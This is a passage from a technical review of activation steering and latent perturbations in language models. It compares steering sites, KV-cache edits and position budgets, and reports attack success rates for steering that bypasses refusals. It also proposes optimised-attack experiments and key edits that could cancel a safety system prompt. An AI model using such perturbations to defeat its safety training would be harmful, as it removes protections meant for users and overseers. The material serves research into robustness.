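On Llama-3.1-8B, perturbations at the attention output and the MLP output had almost the same absolute length and almost the same effect. If each condition had 40 prompts, as in the team's similar experiments, the results at the two sites differ by one prompt. On Mistral-7B, the perturbation at the MLP output was far more effective than the one at the attention output, despite being slightly shorter.

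That gap on Mistral-7B is hard to attribute to the site, because each site used a vector measured there and the control had already shown that the source of the vector can matter more than where it is added. The attention output can also do better than 85.0%. In the control, a push of fixed length 2 there left a success rate of 15.0%, and all outputs at that setting were coherent in the separate test of strengths. The comparison with the MLP instead scaled each push to the token's own activation, and with that scaling, strengths above 1 made the attention push less effective.

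By the second identity, the vector that took Mistral-7B from 100.0% to 0.0% when added to the MLP output would have done the same if added to the residual stream leaving the block. The team reports that the residual stream did not work as a steering site in this range of strengths, but their smallest push there was 25% of the stream's length. On Mistral-7B that is about 5.5, or eight times as long as the successful push at the MLP output. They also used a different vector.

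The same identity casts doubt on the previous section's result for RWKV-6, a recurrent model in which steering the residual stream seemed to have no effect. Each RWKV-6 block ends with channel-mix, its counterpart to an MLP, and adds the output to the residual stream. Adding a vector to that output should therefore be equivalent to adding it to the stream leaving the block. But random vectors of length about 13.5 at the channel-mix output lowered attack success from 47.5% to 15.0%, with 85% of outputs coherent, while random vectors added to the stream leaving the block had hardly any effect at lengths from about 10 to over 2,000.

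If the two experiments perturbed the same blocks, random vectors of equal length should have had similar effects, because the channel-mix output goes directly into the residual stream. A difference in set-up or a bug in the code could explain the mismatch. Until someone explains it, the RWKV-6 result is weak evidence that the residual stream is a poor place to inject perturbations.

### A study that favours the attention output

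Bianco and Shiller (2026), in *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, found that perturbing the attention output had a larger effect than perturbing the residual stream. They gave Gemma-2-9B-it a game in which it picks 1, 2 or 3 and scores that many points. Some prompts said that choosing 3 would bring a feeling of pain, and others that choosing 2 would bring pleasure. They measured the logit for "2" minus the logit for "3", which was 1.25 without any perturbation.

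The perturbation was the average activation for pleasure prompts minus the average for pain prompts, scaled to length 1 and added at the final prompt position with strengths from −200 to 200. A positive strength should favour "2". Adding the vector to the attention output of block 14 raised the margin by up to 2.00 and lowered it by up to 2.19. Adding it to the residual stream leaving block 15 raised the margin by up to 0.94 and lowered it by up to 1.56.

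The two sites were steered at the same position and over the same range of absolute lengths, but in different blocks and with different vectors. Bianco and Shiller also steered the residual stream leaving block 14, which allows a closer comparison. Strengths of 200 and −200 there changed the margin by +1.19 and −1.03. The attention output therefore still has the advantage within the same block, where only one MLP separates the two points.

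The choice of block matters a good deal in this experiment. The effect changed sign in the stream leaving block 13, where a strength of 200 lowered the margin by 0.69 and −200 raised it by 0.56. Gemma 2 normalises its attention output, so if δ was added before that step, its length on reaching the stream was not the nominal 200.

Even within one block, each site had its own vector, so the advantage could come from a better vector at the attention output. To check their code, Bianco and Shiller replaced the pleasure-minus-pain vector in the stream leaving block 15 with one that points directly from "3" to "2" in the model's output matrix. With the site, position and length unchanged, the margin now rose by 49.8 and fell by 59.2, which gives an idea of how much the vector matters.

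Changing the vector made the effect roughly 40 to 50 times as large, while changing the site at most about doubled it. The pleasure-minus-pain vector has a far smaller effect than the largest that a perturbation of length 200 can have in the residual stream.

The attention output also seems to have little influence on this choice without a large added vector. Replacing the whole attention output of block 14 with its average for pleasure prompts or with its average for pain prompts gave margins that differed by only 0.06. Adding a very large vector at a site can change the model's choice even if that site normally has little influence on it.

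### Steering before the output projection

Some methods that steer "attention" perturb the heads before the output projection, which makes them harder to compare with steering at the MLP output. *Exploring Diverse Generation Paths via Inference-Time Stiefel Activation Steering* (Zhu, Cheung and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to make a model's answers more varied. The method generates several answers to one prompt in parallel and, at every token, adds a different vector to each run's head outputs in one layer. It chooses vectors that are orthogonal to one another and spread the runs' activations apart.

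These vectors come from an optimisation whose objective is based on the spread of the activations at the site itself, not on what later layers do with them. An attacker's search would instead use a loss on the model's output, so a site that suits this method may not suit an attack.

The size of the vectors also depends on the runs. If the columns of a matrix H hold the head outputs of the parallel runs, each added vector has length

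√C · ‖H‖₂,

where C is a constant, set to 0.1 or 0.5 in the main experiments, and ‖H‖₂ is the largest singular value of H. For 20 runs with head outputs of equal length L that all point in nearly the same direction, ‖H‖₂ is about √20 · L. With C = 0.5, each added vector is then about 3.2 times as long as the activation it modifies. If the 20 activations were at right angles to one another, ‖H‖₂ would be L and each added vector only 0.7 times as long. The same C can therefore mean a large perturbation at one site and a much smaller one at another.

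Zhu and colleagues' main experiments compare this method with ordinary random sampling. Moving it to the MLP output would change the activations that set the perturbation's size, the vectors themselves and their route into the residual stream. A vector v added before the attention output projection reaches the stream as vW_O, which may differ in length from v. So if attention steering beat MLP steering at the same C, that would not show that the attention output is more sensitive. For a fair comparison, one would measure the length of vW_O and add a vector of that length at the MLP output.

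### What would optimised attacks show?

The results above can't rank the sites by vulnerability, because a site where steering is weak may still be open to a strong attack. The closest evidence from optimised vectors comes from Sinii and colleagues, discussed in the previous section, who found that a vector trained just after attention did as well as one trained for the stream entering the block. But they tested only one block and one harmless aim, their vectors had to work across many prompts, and they didn't test the MLP output.

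In *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* (2024), Mack and Turner optimise vectors at an MLP output to cause a large change in a later layer's activations, without specifying an output in advance. In a model that adds the MLP output to the residual stream unchanged, they would find the same vectors by searching in the stream entering the next block, so their choice of site is not evidence that MLP outputs are more vulnerable. Chen and colleagues run a similar search in the residual stream entering a block.

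None of the comparisons above optimises an attack at all three sites under the same budget. An experiment that did so could start with a calculation that needs no search. Let x, x̃ and x′ be the residual stream entering a block, between attention and the MLP, and leaving the block, with all positions joined into one long vector. Let g be the gradient of the attacker's loss at each point. The chain rule gives

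g(x̃) = g(x′) + J_Mᵀ g(x′)

g(x) = g(x̃) + J_Aᵀ g(x̃),

where J_M and J_A are the matrices of derivatives of the MLP and attention sub-layers, including their normalisation. Moving the perturbation one sub-layer earlier adds one term to the gradient. That term can make the gradient longer or shorter, depending on whether the sub-layer reinforces the effect of δ or counteracts it. In one dimension, a sub-layer with slope 0.2 makes the earlier gradient 1.2 times as large, and one with slope −0.2 makes it 0.8 times as large.

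A single backward pass gives the gradient of the loss with respect to the residual stream, the attention output and the MLP output. For very small perturbations of equal size, the point with the longest gradient is the one where a perturbation can change the loss most. Larger perturbations can change how the later layers respond, so comparing the three points then requires searching for a strong perturbation at each one.

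The search should use a model that doesn't normalise its sub-layer outputs, and keep the prompts, token positions, loss, judge and number of steps the same at all three points. It should also use the same absolute ε at each point, but tune the step size separately because the best value may differ between points. Several random starts would reduce the risk that one unlucky search determines the ranking. The result to report for each point is the smallest ε that reaches a fixed attack success rate, such as 50%, measured separately for per-prompt and universal perturbations. The successful outputs should also be checked for coherence.

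The identities also let us test the code. Searches at two equivalent points, such as the MLP output of block 9 and the residual stream entering block 10, should agree, so comparing them would reveal a mismatch like the one on RWKV-6 before anyone drew conclusions about the sites.

Finally, the experiment should apply each optimised δ at the other two points and compare it with the vectors optimised there. If the transferred vectors do worse but the vectors optimised at each point do equally well at the same ε, the points need different vectors but are equally vulnerable. If the vectors optimised at one point need a larger ε to do as well as those at the others, across many restarts, that point is harder to attack.

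## What changes when cached keys and values are perturbed instead?

Adding a steering vector to cached values can change how a model reasons or writes code, and at moderate strengths the text stays coherent. Results for cached keys are less consistent, partly because researchers have changed keys in very different ways. None of the cache-editing studies in this section measured refusals. The one experiment here that measured them perturbed the residual stream, then tested how much of the effect passed through attention scores and how much through values.

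### One edit after the prompt

Belitsky and colleagues introduced cache steering in July 2025 to make small models reason step by step. They build the steering vectors from pairs of prompts that contain solved examples, with the reasoning in one prompt and only the answers in the other. In every layer, they take the difference between the two prompts' keys and values at the final token, then average these differences over all the pairs. At test time, after the model processes a new prompt, the one-off edit described earlier adds the averages to one token's cached key and value in every layer. The model then generates its answer as usual.

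The edit adds almost no running time. On one GPU, the model took about 10 milliseconds per token with or without it, compared with about 15 with ordinary activation steering, which has to intervene at every token.

The team argues that cache steering is more stable because it makes a single edit and adds nothing after the prompt. Ordinary activation steering changes the activations at each new token, which earlier changes also affect through attention, so small changes can add up until the text degrades.

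But a single edit can still be too strong. In a test of reasoning styles, one vector was meant to make a 360-million-parameter model state a strategy and then carry it out. Every answer began with "Strategy:", but about half then repeated the word in a loop. The team suggested that the vector may have been applied too strongly. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, Llama-3.2-1B did best with a value strength of about 6. Above 8, its accuracy fell below 52%, compared with 53.67% with no edit.

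The comparison with activation steering covers six models and four reasoning benchmarks. Cache steering was more accurate in 19 of the 24 combinations, and its average advantage across all 24 was about 1.1 percentage points. Activation steering beat the unmodified models by only about 0.3 points on average, so cache steering's gain over them was also small. Llama-3.1-70B gained more from cache steering, rising from 66.22% to 73.63% on a set of maths problems, but the team reports no activation steering result for that model.

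These results don't isolate the effect of editing only once, because cache steering changed every layer at one prompt token, while activation steering changed one layer at every answer token. The tuning was also uneven. For activation steering, the team tried three strengths and a few middle layers, with a fixed set of example prompts. For cache steering, it also tuned the number of prompt pairs and the number of solved examples in each. A cleaner test would perturb the residual stream once, at the same prompt token and in every layer.

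Most of this evidence is about values, not keys. The team's listed settings have a key strength of 0 for every model and benchmark except one, where it is 0.2. In a separate test on Llama-3.2-1B, varying the key strength from 0 to 0.4 changed accuracy only slightly, with the best result (56.4%) at 0.3.

### Adding to keys and adding to values

Key edits did much more damage in *Knowledge Packs* (Pustovit, 2026), which used cache edits to make models write more defensive code, with error handling and input checks. The steering vectors came from 30 pairs of code examples, each with one careful and one sloppy example. Pustovit first added them to both keys and values. At strength 1.0, coherence, measured as the share of outputs that are syntactically valid, fell to 27%.

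Editing only the values worked much better. The scores below are counts of defensive coding patterns, from 0 to 9, averaged over 15 tasks.

| Strength | 0 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 7.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B score | 0.60 | 1.13 | 1.60 | 1.93 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-8B coherence | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 20% | 27% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B score | 1.47 | 2.00 | 2.47 | 2.33 | 1.93 | 1.33 | 0.20 |
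| Llama-3.1-8B coherence | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 93% | 27% |

Qwen's text collapsed between strengths 2 and 3, and Llama's between 5 and 7. Even the best value edits had less effect than putting the code examples in the prompt, which scored 3.67 on Qwen and 3.80 on Llama.

The scores are also noisy. With 15 tasks, one extra pattern in one answer raises the average by 0.07. In another test by Pustovit, defensive-coding edits at the same strengths scored only 1.27 on Qwen (strength 2.0) and 1.87 on Llama (strength 1.5).

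A perturbation can leave text coherent but make answers less accurate. When Pustovit gave Qwen the facts needed to answer a set of questions, it answered 72.5% correctly. Adding a vector for formal, detailed writing to the cached values in the middle layers at strength 2.0 cut this to 40.5%. Strengths up to 0.7 did no measurable harm.

Most of the coding effect came from the middle third of the layers. On Qwen, editing only those layers scored 1.93, the same as editing all of them. On Llama it scored 2.27, against 2.47 for all layers, which is 80% of the gain over the unedited model. Pustovit reports 92%, but that is the ratio of the two scores without subtracting the unedited model's score. Editing the last third did almost nothing on either model (0.67 on Qwen and 1.47 on Llama). Editing the first third raised the score on Qwen (1.20) but not on Llama (1.33).

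### Why position matters more for keys

Pustovit blames the failure of key edits on rotary position encoding, which many current models use to represent the order of tokens. The method splits each key into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. It rotates queries in the same way but leaves values alone. If R(n) is the rotation for position n, the match between a query at position m and a key at position n is

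(R(m)q) · (R(n)k) = q · R(n − m)k,

so it depends on the distance between the tokens and not on where they are in the text.

Subtracting one stored key from another can therefore leave a large difference even when their content is the same. Suppose two tokens have identical keys before rotation but are three positions apart. In the usual scheme, the fastest-turning pair of coordinates rotates by one radian per position, so the two copies of that pair differ by three radians, about 172 degrees. They point in nearly opposite directions, and their difference is almost twice as long as either copy. Subtracting two identical values would give zero whatever their positions.

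The explanation holds only if the keys come from different positions. If the original key and the two example keys all have position n, then

R(n)k + R(n)k₁ − R(n)k₂ = R(n)(k + k₁ − k₂),

and the sum has the correct rotation. One could test the explanation by undoing the rotation before subtracting the keys, then rotating the result for the position where it will go.

Rotation may not be the only cause. A change to a key acts through the softmax, so raising a token's score by 5 multiplies its weight relative to the other tokens by about 148. A change to a value does not pass through this exponential. A strength of 1.0 may therefore be a far larger intervention for keys than for values.

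Rotation might also help explain why Belitsky and colleagues got so little from changing keys. Their prompts with reasoning are longer than those without, so the final tokens they compare are at different positions. If they took the keys straight from the cache, their averages mix keys with different rotations.

Rotary encoding makes it harder to average keys and reuse the average at other positions, as a steering vector requires, but it doesn't protect a model from an optimised key perturbation. A gradient search changes the stored key at its actual position, and the gradient already accounts for the rotation of the query that attends to it.

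### Multiplying keys by a number

Kang and Kim (2026), in *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection*, multiplied cached entries by a number instead of adding a vector, to make models follow formatting instructions more reliably. Scaling keys worked better than scaling values. They multiplied the keys of the instruction tokens by a factor α, set to 100 in the main experiments.

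The method also filters out bad outputs. At each step, it computes the next token with and without the scaled keys, and accepts the steered token only if the unmodified model assigned it at least half the probability of that model's own first choice. Otherwise it halves the number of scaled layers and tries again. If nothing passes, it uses the unmodified output. The method therefore re-applies the scaling throughout the answer, unlike cache steering.

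Scaling the keys raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 77.5% to 81.8% on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as avoiding commas. Scaling the values also helped, but less than scaling the keys across the range of factors tested.

This doesn't contradict Pustovit's result, because multiplying a key avoids the rotation problem. Scaling leaves the angle of each pair unchanged:

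αR(n)k = R(n)(αk).

Multiplying a key by 100 is the same as adding 99 copies of the key to itself, so it becomes 100 times as long but keeps the same direction.

Scaling a key by α also multiplies its score by α. Suppose two instruction tokens have scores of 0.05 and −0.05, and another token has a score of 0. With α = 100, the scores become 5 and −5, and the weights relative to the third token become about 148 and 0.007. So the method makes positive scores more positive and negative scores more negative, which can leave some instruction tokens with almost no attention.

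Once one token has nearly all the weight, increasing α further changes little, which fits Kang and Kim's finding that accuracy was stable for factors from 10 to 100,000. The head can still only average the values it already had, as the convex-hull argument implies. Multiplying a value by 100, however, multiplies its contribution to the head's output by 100, with no upper limit. This difference probably explains part of the advantage of scaling keys, though Kang and Kim don't settle the cause.

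The filter, which reduces the number of scaled layers for implausible tokens, also matters. Without it, scaling a fixed number of layers helped slightly when that number was one or two, but scaling more made accuracy fall steeply. Pustovit reports that key edits collapsed without any such filter. The two studies also used different tasks and edited different tokens, so neither can be used to rank keys against values in general. That would require comparing addition with multiplication at both sites, on the same tokens, with correct rotations and no filter.

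### Damaging the stored keys

Hossain and colleagues perturbed cached keys to cause errors rather than to steer the model. They added random noise, replaced some keys with zeros, or rotated keys by 15 to 45 degrees. They also describe an optimised search but do not report its results separately in their main tables.

A token whose key is replaced with zeros still receives attention, although the team describes this as removal. A zero key gives a score of 0 with every query, and the softmax turns that score into a positive weight, so the token's value still contributes to the output. If the token's score was previously −3, its weight relative to the others rises about twentyfold.

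The damage varied widely. Rotation cut GPT-2 Medium's next-token accuracy by 16.7%, while zeroing left LLaMA-2 7B's accuracy unchanged. Strong perturbations reduced accuracy on a sentiment task by over 23%. The same perturbations lowered the score from 77.4 to 7.2 on SQuAD, where the model has to pick out the exact words that answer a question. Copying an exact span probably depends more on attending to the right tokens than judging a sentence's tone does.

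Perturbing the keys continuously did more harm than perturbing them occasionally. In systems that look up documents before answering, changes made before the lookup had little effect, but changes to the keys of the retrieved text made answers less faithful to their sources and increased the amount of invented content.

The evidence on which layers are most vulnerable is weak. Hossain and colleagues conclude that the middle layers are, but they ran most of the layer tests on DistilBERT, which reads a whole text at once and has no cache. Perturbing layer 3 shifted its output only slightly more than perturbing layer 1 (a KL divergence of 0.0447 against 0.0367, where 0 means identical distributions). GPT-2 Medium does have a cache, and its accuracy didn't change in eight of nine combinations of layer and perturbation size.

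Their test of defences is uninformative for a similar reason. The attack did not lower the scores of LLaMA-2 7B or GPT-2 Medium, which were 60.0% under attack both with and without a defence.

A change of length ε to a key shifts its attention score by at most ε‖q‖/√d, where d is the width of the key. In the same paper, Hossain and colleagues state a theoretical bound of this kind for the model's next-token scores, but their derivation covers only the attention scores within a layer. It omits the values and all later layers, which can amplify the change.

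### Replacing a block of the cache

In *Whose Narrative is it Anyway?*, Ganesh, Iyer and Sankar Ananthan (2025) replaced cached keys and values with those from another conversation, a method they call History Swapping. They asked four Qwen 3 models to explain how espresso extraction works. Partway through the answer, they overwrote the most recent part of the cache with entries from a run about the life cycle of a star.

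The experiments covered 324 configurations, varying the model, the length of the answer, when the swap happened, the share of the cache replaced and the layers affected. The topic clearly changed in 64 of them, or about 20%, and all 64 involved swaps across every layer. The reported totals imply that 108 configurations swapped every layer, so about 59% of those succeeded. Swaps limited to the first or last quarter of the layers never changed the topic.

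This is compatible with Pustovit's finding that most of the effect of a value edit comes from the middle layers, because Ganesh and colleagues never swapped the middle layers alone. A partial swap also leaves most layers attending to the original conversation.

The fraction of the cache replaced had no simple effect on the output. In one comparison on Qwen 3 8B, the swap happened 40% of the way through a 2,048-token answer. Replacing 25% of the cache changed the topic about 800 tokens later. Replacing 50% made the model repeat itself until it ran out of tokens, and replacing 75% changed the topic at once. Each fraction has only one run in this comparison, so some of the difference could be chance.

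The models often kept parts of the original plan. Even after long passages about stars, they tended to finish with a table about espresso. The unreplaced part of the cache still held the original request, so the models could return to it. Swaps in the last quarter of the layers could disturb local structure without changing the topic. On Qwen 3 14B, one such swap made a numbered list go back from item 8 to item 6. The effect appeared when the swap came 40% or 60% of the way through the answer, but not at 20%.

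History Swapping also puts keys at the wrong positions, because the printed algorithm copies the start of the star conversation into the end of the espresso one without rotating the keys again for their new positions. If the swap replaces the last 200 entries of an 800-entry cache, the star text appears to be 600 positions further back than it is. This does less damage than subtracting mismatched keys, because each replacement key is still intact and all of them are off by the same distance, which preserves their order.

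All the runs used the same pair of topics. The copied block also starts at the beginning of the star conversation, so it includes the request about stars. The model may therefore change topic because of this second request, not because the cache is unusually fragile.

### What refusal steering reveals about keys

Only one of these studies measured safety behaviour, and it didn't edit the cache.

| Study | What it changed | Outcome measured | Safety behaviour? |
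|---|---|---|---|
| Belitsky and colleagues | Mostly cached values at one prompt token | Reasoning accuracy and style | No |
| Pustovit | Cached values, and at first keys too | Coding style, coherence, factual accuracy | No |
| Kang and Kim | Cached keys of instructions, or values for comparison | Instruction following, text quality | No |
| Hossain and colleagues | Cached keys | Accuracy, shift in output | No |
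| Ganesh and colleagues | A block of cached keys and values | Topic and structure | No |
| Cheng and colleagues | Residual stream, with attention scores or values held fixed | Refusal and compliance | Yes |

In the experiment described earlier, Cheng and colleagues held either the attention weights or the values at their unsteered levels. The average losses given there are in percentage points of attack success rate and combine tests that induced refusal with tests that bypassed it. The bypass tests are closer to an attack, and the table gives their attack success rates on 100 harmful prompts.

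| Model | Steered normally | Attention weights fixed | Values fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 80% | 74% | 6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 85% | 70% | 25% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 83% | 70% | 33% |

Fixing the weights caused an average drop of 11 points here, compared with about 6 when the aim was to induce refusal. Values mattered far more in both directions. This is consistent with a separate analysis of which connections carried the steering effect, in which almost none of the most important ones led into queries or keys.

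So a defence that only kept attention scores normal would do little against this kind of steering. The result also makes cached values a natural place to look for changes in refusal. But a one-off edit might have less effect, because Cheng and colleagues steered the answer tokens as well as the prompt.

The experiment measured how much one type of vector relies on attention scores, not how much a perturbation designed to change those scores could achieve, so it doesn't show that key edits are weak. Editing only selected keys also avoids the cancellation that weakens a shift shared by all of them. Kang and Kim's results confirm that changing the keys of particular tokens can affect what a model writes.

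Keys could matter for refusals if they determine how much the model attends to its safety instructions. In Arditi and colleagues' test of Llama-2 7B, the default system prompt prevented most of the attacks that succeeded without it. A key edit that stopped later tokens from attending to such a prompt might undo much of that protection without changing any values. Testing this would require editing the prompt's keys and counting refusals, with the same kind of edit to unrelated tokens as a control.

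## How do token positions change the strength of a perturbation?

A perturbation usually has more effect when it covers more positions, partly because it is larger in total and gives an optimiser more values to adjust. But when Zhu and Zhu added a steering vector only at the final prompt position, it often kept much of the effect of steering throughout the answer and did less damage to the model's general ability.

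### What each position can reach

A δ at the final prompt position can change the first answer token directly, even at the output of the last block. At an earlier position, such as "boil" in "How do I boil an egg?", it can affect the answer only through later attention steps.

The choice of layer therefore limits a perturbation more at earlier positions than at the final prompt position. In a model with 32 blocks, a δ added at "boil" before the first block can influence later tokens through all 32 attention sub-layers, while one added there before the last block can do so through only one. A δ at the final prompt position can affect the next-token prediction directly at any depth.

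Adding δ to the last block's output at the final prompt position changes no cached keys or values, because the block computes them from its input. δ can then affect the answer only by changing the first token. Under greedy decoding, the answer stays the same unless δ changes which token is most probable. If δ changes the first token from "I" to "Sure", the rest is exactly what the unperturbed model would write after "Sure". A δ added in an earlier block also changes the keys and values that later blocks compute at that position, so it can affect the answer through the cache as well as through the first token.

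Perturbing answer positions applies the perturbation again at every step, which could strengthen its effect. Suppose each token attends equally to all the tokens so far. After a 50-token prompt and 450 answer tokens, one perturbed prompt token receives 0.2% of the attention. If the answer tokens are perturbed too, perturbed tokens receive about 90%. Real attention is far from uniform, though, and a brief perturbation can have lasting effects even if later tokens hardly attend to the perturbed one, because the first words of an answer influence what follows.

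Chen, Dong and Xie (2026), in *Adaptive Probe-based Steering for Robust LLM Jailbreaking*, do not perturb the last layer's output because adding the same fixed vector there at every step favours the same tokens each time, which easily causes repetition.

Attention can carry traces of a perturbation to much later tokens. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) gave OLMo 3 32B a prompt containing nine numbered sentences and added the same vector to every token of one sentence. They trained a linear classifier to identify that sentence from the residual stream at the last prompt token. When they added a vector four times as long as a typical residual vector after the first block, the classifier was right 99.1% of the time, compared with 11.1% for guessing. They never perturbed the last token itself, so the information must have reached it through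 attention.

Even networks with random, untrained weights carried some of this information. With a perturbation vector eight times the typical length, a classifier identified the sentence 31.5% of the time at a token just after the list, and 21.5% of the time after 256 more tokens. Without a perturbation, both figures were about 11%.

A perturbation can leave a readable trace without changing what the model writes. The pretrained model itself correctly identified the altered sentence 89.6% of the time when the vector was injected after the first block, but only 37.7% of the time when it was injected after the seventh. The later vector still had 57 attention sub-layers ahead of it, compared with 63 for the earlier one. That difference probably doesn't explain the whole drop, so the early blocks may also process the perturbation in a way that makes it easier to use.

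### How a budget grows with the number of positions

If each of n positions has a separate limit of ε, the total length of the perturbation can reach ε√n, which is 8ε for 64 positions. Keeping the total length to ε, the limit for a single position, would leave each of the 64 positions only ε/8 if they all get the same amount.

How much the extra positions help depends on how sensitive the attacker's loss is at each one. Let gᵢ be the gradient of the loss at position i. For small perturbations, the largest possible change in the loss is

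ε(‖g₁‖ + … + ‖gₙ‖)

if ε limits each position, and

ε√(‖g₁‖² + … + ‖gₙ‖²)

if ε limits the total length. The table applies these formulas to two invented cases with ε = 1. In the "even" case, the gradient has length 1 at all 64 positions. In the "concentrated" case, it has length 1 at the final prompt position and 0.01 at each of the other 63.

| Perturbation | Total length | Change in loss, even case | Change in loss, concentrated case |
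|---|---|---|---|
| Final prompt position only, length 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 64 positions, length 1 at each | 8 | 64 | 1.63 |
| 64 positions, best split of a total length of 1 | 1 | 8 | 1.003 |
| 64 positions, same vector at each, total length 1 | 1 | At most 8 | At most 0.20 |

In the even case, perturbing all 64 positions with a separate limit at each is 64 times as effective as perturbing one. One factor of 8 comes from the perturbation's greater total length, and the other comes from having more positions where a change affects the loss. In the concentrated case, the other 63 positions add little under either rule.

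An ideal optimiser with a fixed total budget can never do worse when it gains access to more positions, because it can still put the whole perturbation on the final one. It is therefore unsurprising if perturbing all positions beats perturbing only the final one, even at equal total length, and the size of the gap is more informative. A steering vector has no such guarantee, because when it is added at every position, most of the total length can fall on positions that have little effect, or the vector can have opposite effects at different positions.

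Using a separate vector at each of 64 positions gives an optimiser 262,144 free numbers in Llama-3.1-8B's residual stream, compared with 4,096 for a single position. Sharing one vector across all 64 positions keeps the count at 4,096, although the perturbation's total length grows as it does with separate vectors. Testing both would therefore help to distinguish the effect of greater total length from that of more free numbers.

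When a perturbation covers the answer, its total L2 norm also depends on how much the model writes. With a limit of ε at each answer token, the total can reach 4ε for a 16-token refusal and about 22.6ε for a 512-token answer. A model that complies at length therefore receives a larger perturbation than one that refuses briefly. Perturbing only the prompt avoids this dependence on answer length.

Similar problems arise when studies report steering effects per unit of vector length. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, measure how quickly the number of outputs containing a concept grows with steering strength, then divide that rate by the vector's length. Their main experiments add the vector to every prompt token in Gemma-2B-IT and LLaMA2-7B-Chat. The score doesn't account for the number of steered tokens, so it isn't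 a fair way to compare this set-up with one that steers only the final prompt position.

Gao and colleagues also use a different range of strengths for each steering configuration. This makes sense because a strength that is mild at one token may ruin the text when applied to all of them. But a larger usable strength at one token doesn't mean the token is more vulnerable. If a model stays coherent up to strength 4 at each of 100 tokens and up to strength 40 at a single token, the perturbation's total Euclidean length is 40 in both cases. The model may also tolerate a larger change at the single token only because changes there have less effect.

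In experiments with steering vectors, more effective steering often did more damage. The researchers split each vector into a part pointing along the change they wanted for a particular prompt and a part perpendicular to it. Reducing the perpendicular part kept the text coherent at higher strengths, but the desired concept also needed a higher strength to appear.

### How many output tokens can one position control?

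*Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (Fort, 2023) found that the number of output tokens an attacker can control grows in proportion to the number of token positions perturbed. Fort optimised perturbations to make the model respond to a prompt of random tokens with an exact target string, also made of random tokens. The study didn't test refusals.

For each number of perturbed positions a, Fort estimated the target length t at which the search succeeded half the time. The results fitted

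t = κa,

where κ is the number of output tokens that one position can control.

| Model | Width of residual stream | Tokens controlled per position (κ) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 512 | 24.2 |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 36.2 |
| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 70.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 128.4 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2,560 | 104.9 |
| Phi-1 | 2,048 | 42.8 |

Fort also limited the search to a random fraction f of each vector's entries. Control fell in the same proportion, giving t = κfa. By this rule, an attacker who can change half the entries at two positions controls as much output as one who can change every entry at one position. The total number of entries the attacker can change therefore seems to matter more than the number of positions. In the Pythia models, controlling one output token took about 15 to 24 entries. Width alone doesn't determine κ, since Phi-1 has the same width as Pythia-1.4B but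 about a third of its κ.

Fort's search did not limit the perturbation's norm, so we can't infer from the law how control grows under a fixed ε. The detailed experiments all perturbed the embeddings entering the first block, so the perturbations passed through every attention sub-layer. Fort tried deeper layers only in exploratory runs. Perturbing an earlier prompt position could give much less control if the perturbation entered near the end of the network.

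In most of Fort's experiments, the perturbation covered the entire prompt, so the single-position result comes from a one-token prompt. That token was also in the final position, with a direct route to the output. Fort tested distance on Pythia-70M by adding unperturbed tokens between the perturbation and the target. Control showed no visible loss up to about 100 tokens, then fell with the logarithm of the prompt's length. With 2,000 tokens in between, one position still controlled about 8 output tokens. An early position can therefore keep about a third of its control even when it can affect the output only through attention, although meaningful text might compete for attention more than random tokens do.

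Fort's results don't imply that attack success rates on refusals grow in proportion to the number of positions. Whether a model refuses may depend mostly on the first few words of its answer. If one position can control over 100 tokens, as in Pythia-1.4B, a second position may add little to an attack with no limit on the perturbation's norm. Additional positions could matter more under a tight limit, but testing this requires an experiment with a fixed ε.

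### Perturbing one step or every step

In a later study, *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested refusals using 100 harmful requests and 12 open models. Their basic attack adds random noise to the hidden state at one layer and one generation step. When that step produces the first answer token, the noise goes into the final prompt position. A multi-step version adds noise before every answer token.

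The noise is larger than the paper's description of small perturbations suggests. Before adding it, Gu and colleagues rescale its entries to have the same mean μ and standard deviation σ as those of the hidden state h. The squared length of any vector of width d is

d(μ² + σ²),

so the noise has exactly the same length as the hidden state. If the mean is close to zero, the noise is also nearly at right angles to the hidden state, and adding it turns the state by about 45 degrees. Repeating this over 50 steps gives a total length about seven times that of a single perturbation if the hidden states have similar lengths.

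Attack success tended to rise as the models generated more tokens under repeated perturbation, though less steadily in models without safety training. The gap between the perturbed and unperturbed output probabilities also grew as the answer went on. Gu and colleagues conclude that the effects of the perturbations accumulate.

The experiment doesn't fully isolate accumulation, because the number of perturbations and the length of the answer increased together. A longer answer gives the judge more text in which to find harmful content than a five-token answer does. The gap in probabilities could also have grown after a single perturbation, because once two answers differ in one word, the model predicts later words from different texts. A cleaner test would fix the answer at 50 tokens and stop the noise after 1, 5 or 50 steps.

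Tests with random noise also underestimate the effect of the strongest perturbation at a given position. When Gu and colleagues instead used a perturbation based on one gradient step, rescaled in the same way, the attack success rate at each model's most vulnerable layer rose from 45% to 74% on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and from 41% to 82% on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Part of the Llama gain may be luck, because three random seeds gave success rates of 42%, 56% and 65% on that model. The judge is another source of error, since it agreed with human labels on only 79% of responses in a separate check.

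The printed formula for the gradient version also looks odd because it adds the gradient of the loss on the target text, which for a small perturbation would make that text less likely. The code may use the opposite sign, or the large step may behave differently from a small one.

### How long does a push need to last?

Zhu and Zhu varied the duration of steering more directly. Their method, Prefix Steering, starts at the final prompt position and stops after a set number of tokens. One-token steering changes only the final prompt position, while five-token steering also covers the first four answer tokens. They compared both with "full steering", which starts at the same position but continues to the end of the answer.

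The main experiments tested four models, with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, on five tasks. One task was to make models more likely to refuse harmful requests, and two were to make answers more positive or polite. The other two were to control whether the final answer to a maths problem appeared in a box or as plain text. Zhu and Zhu measured side effects using multiple-choice questions on general knowledge and reasoning, or the accuracy of the maths answers.

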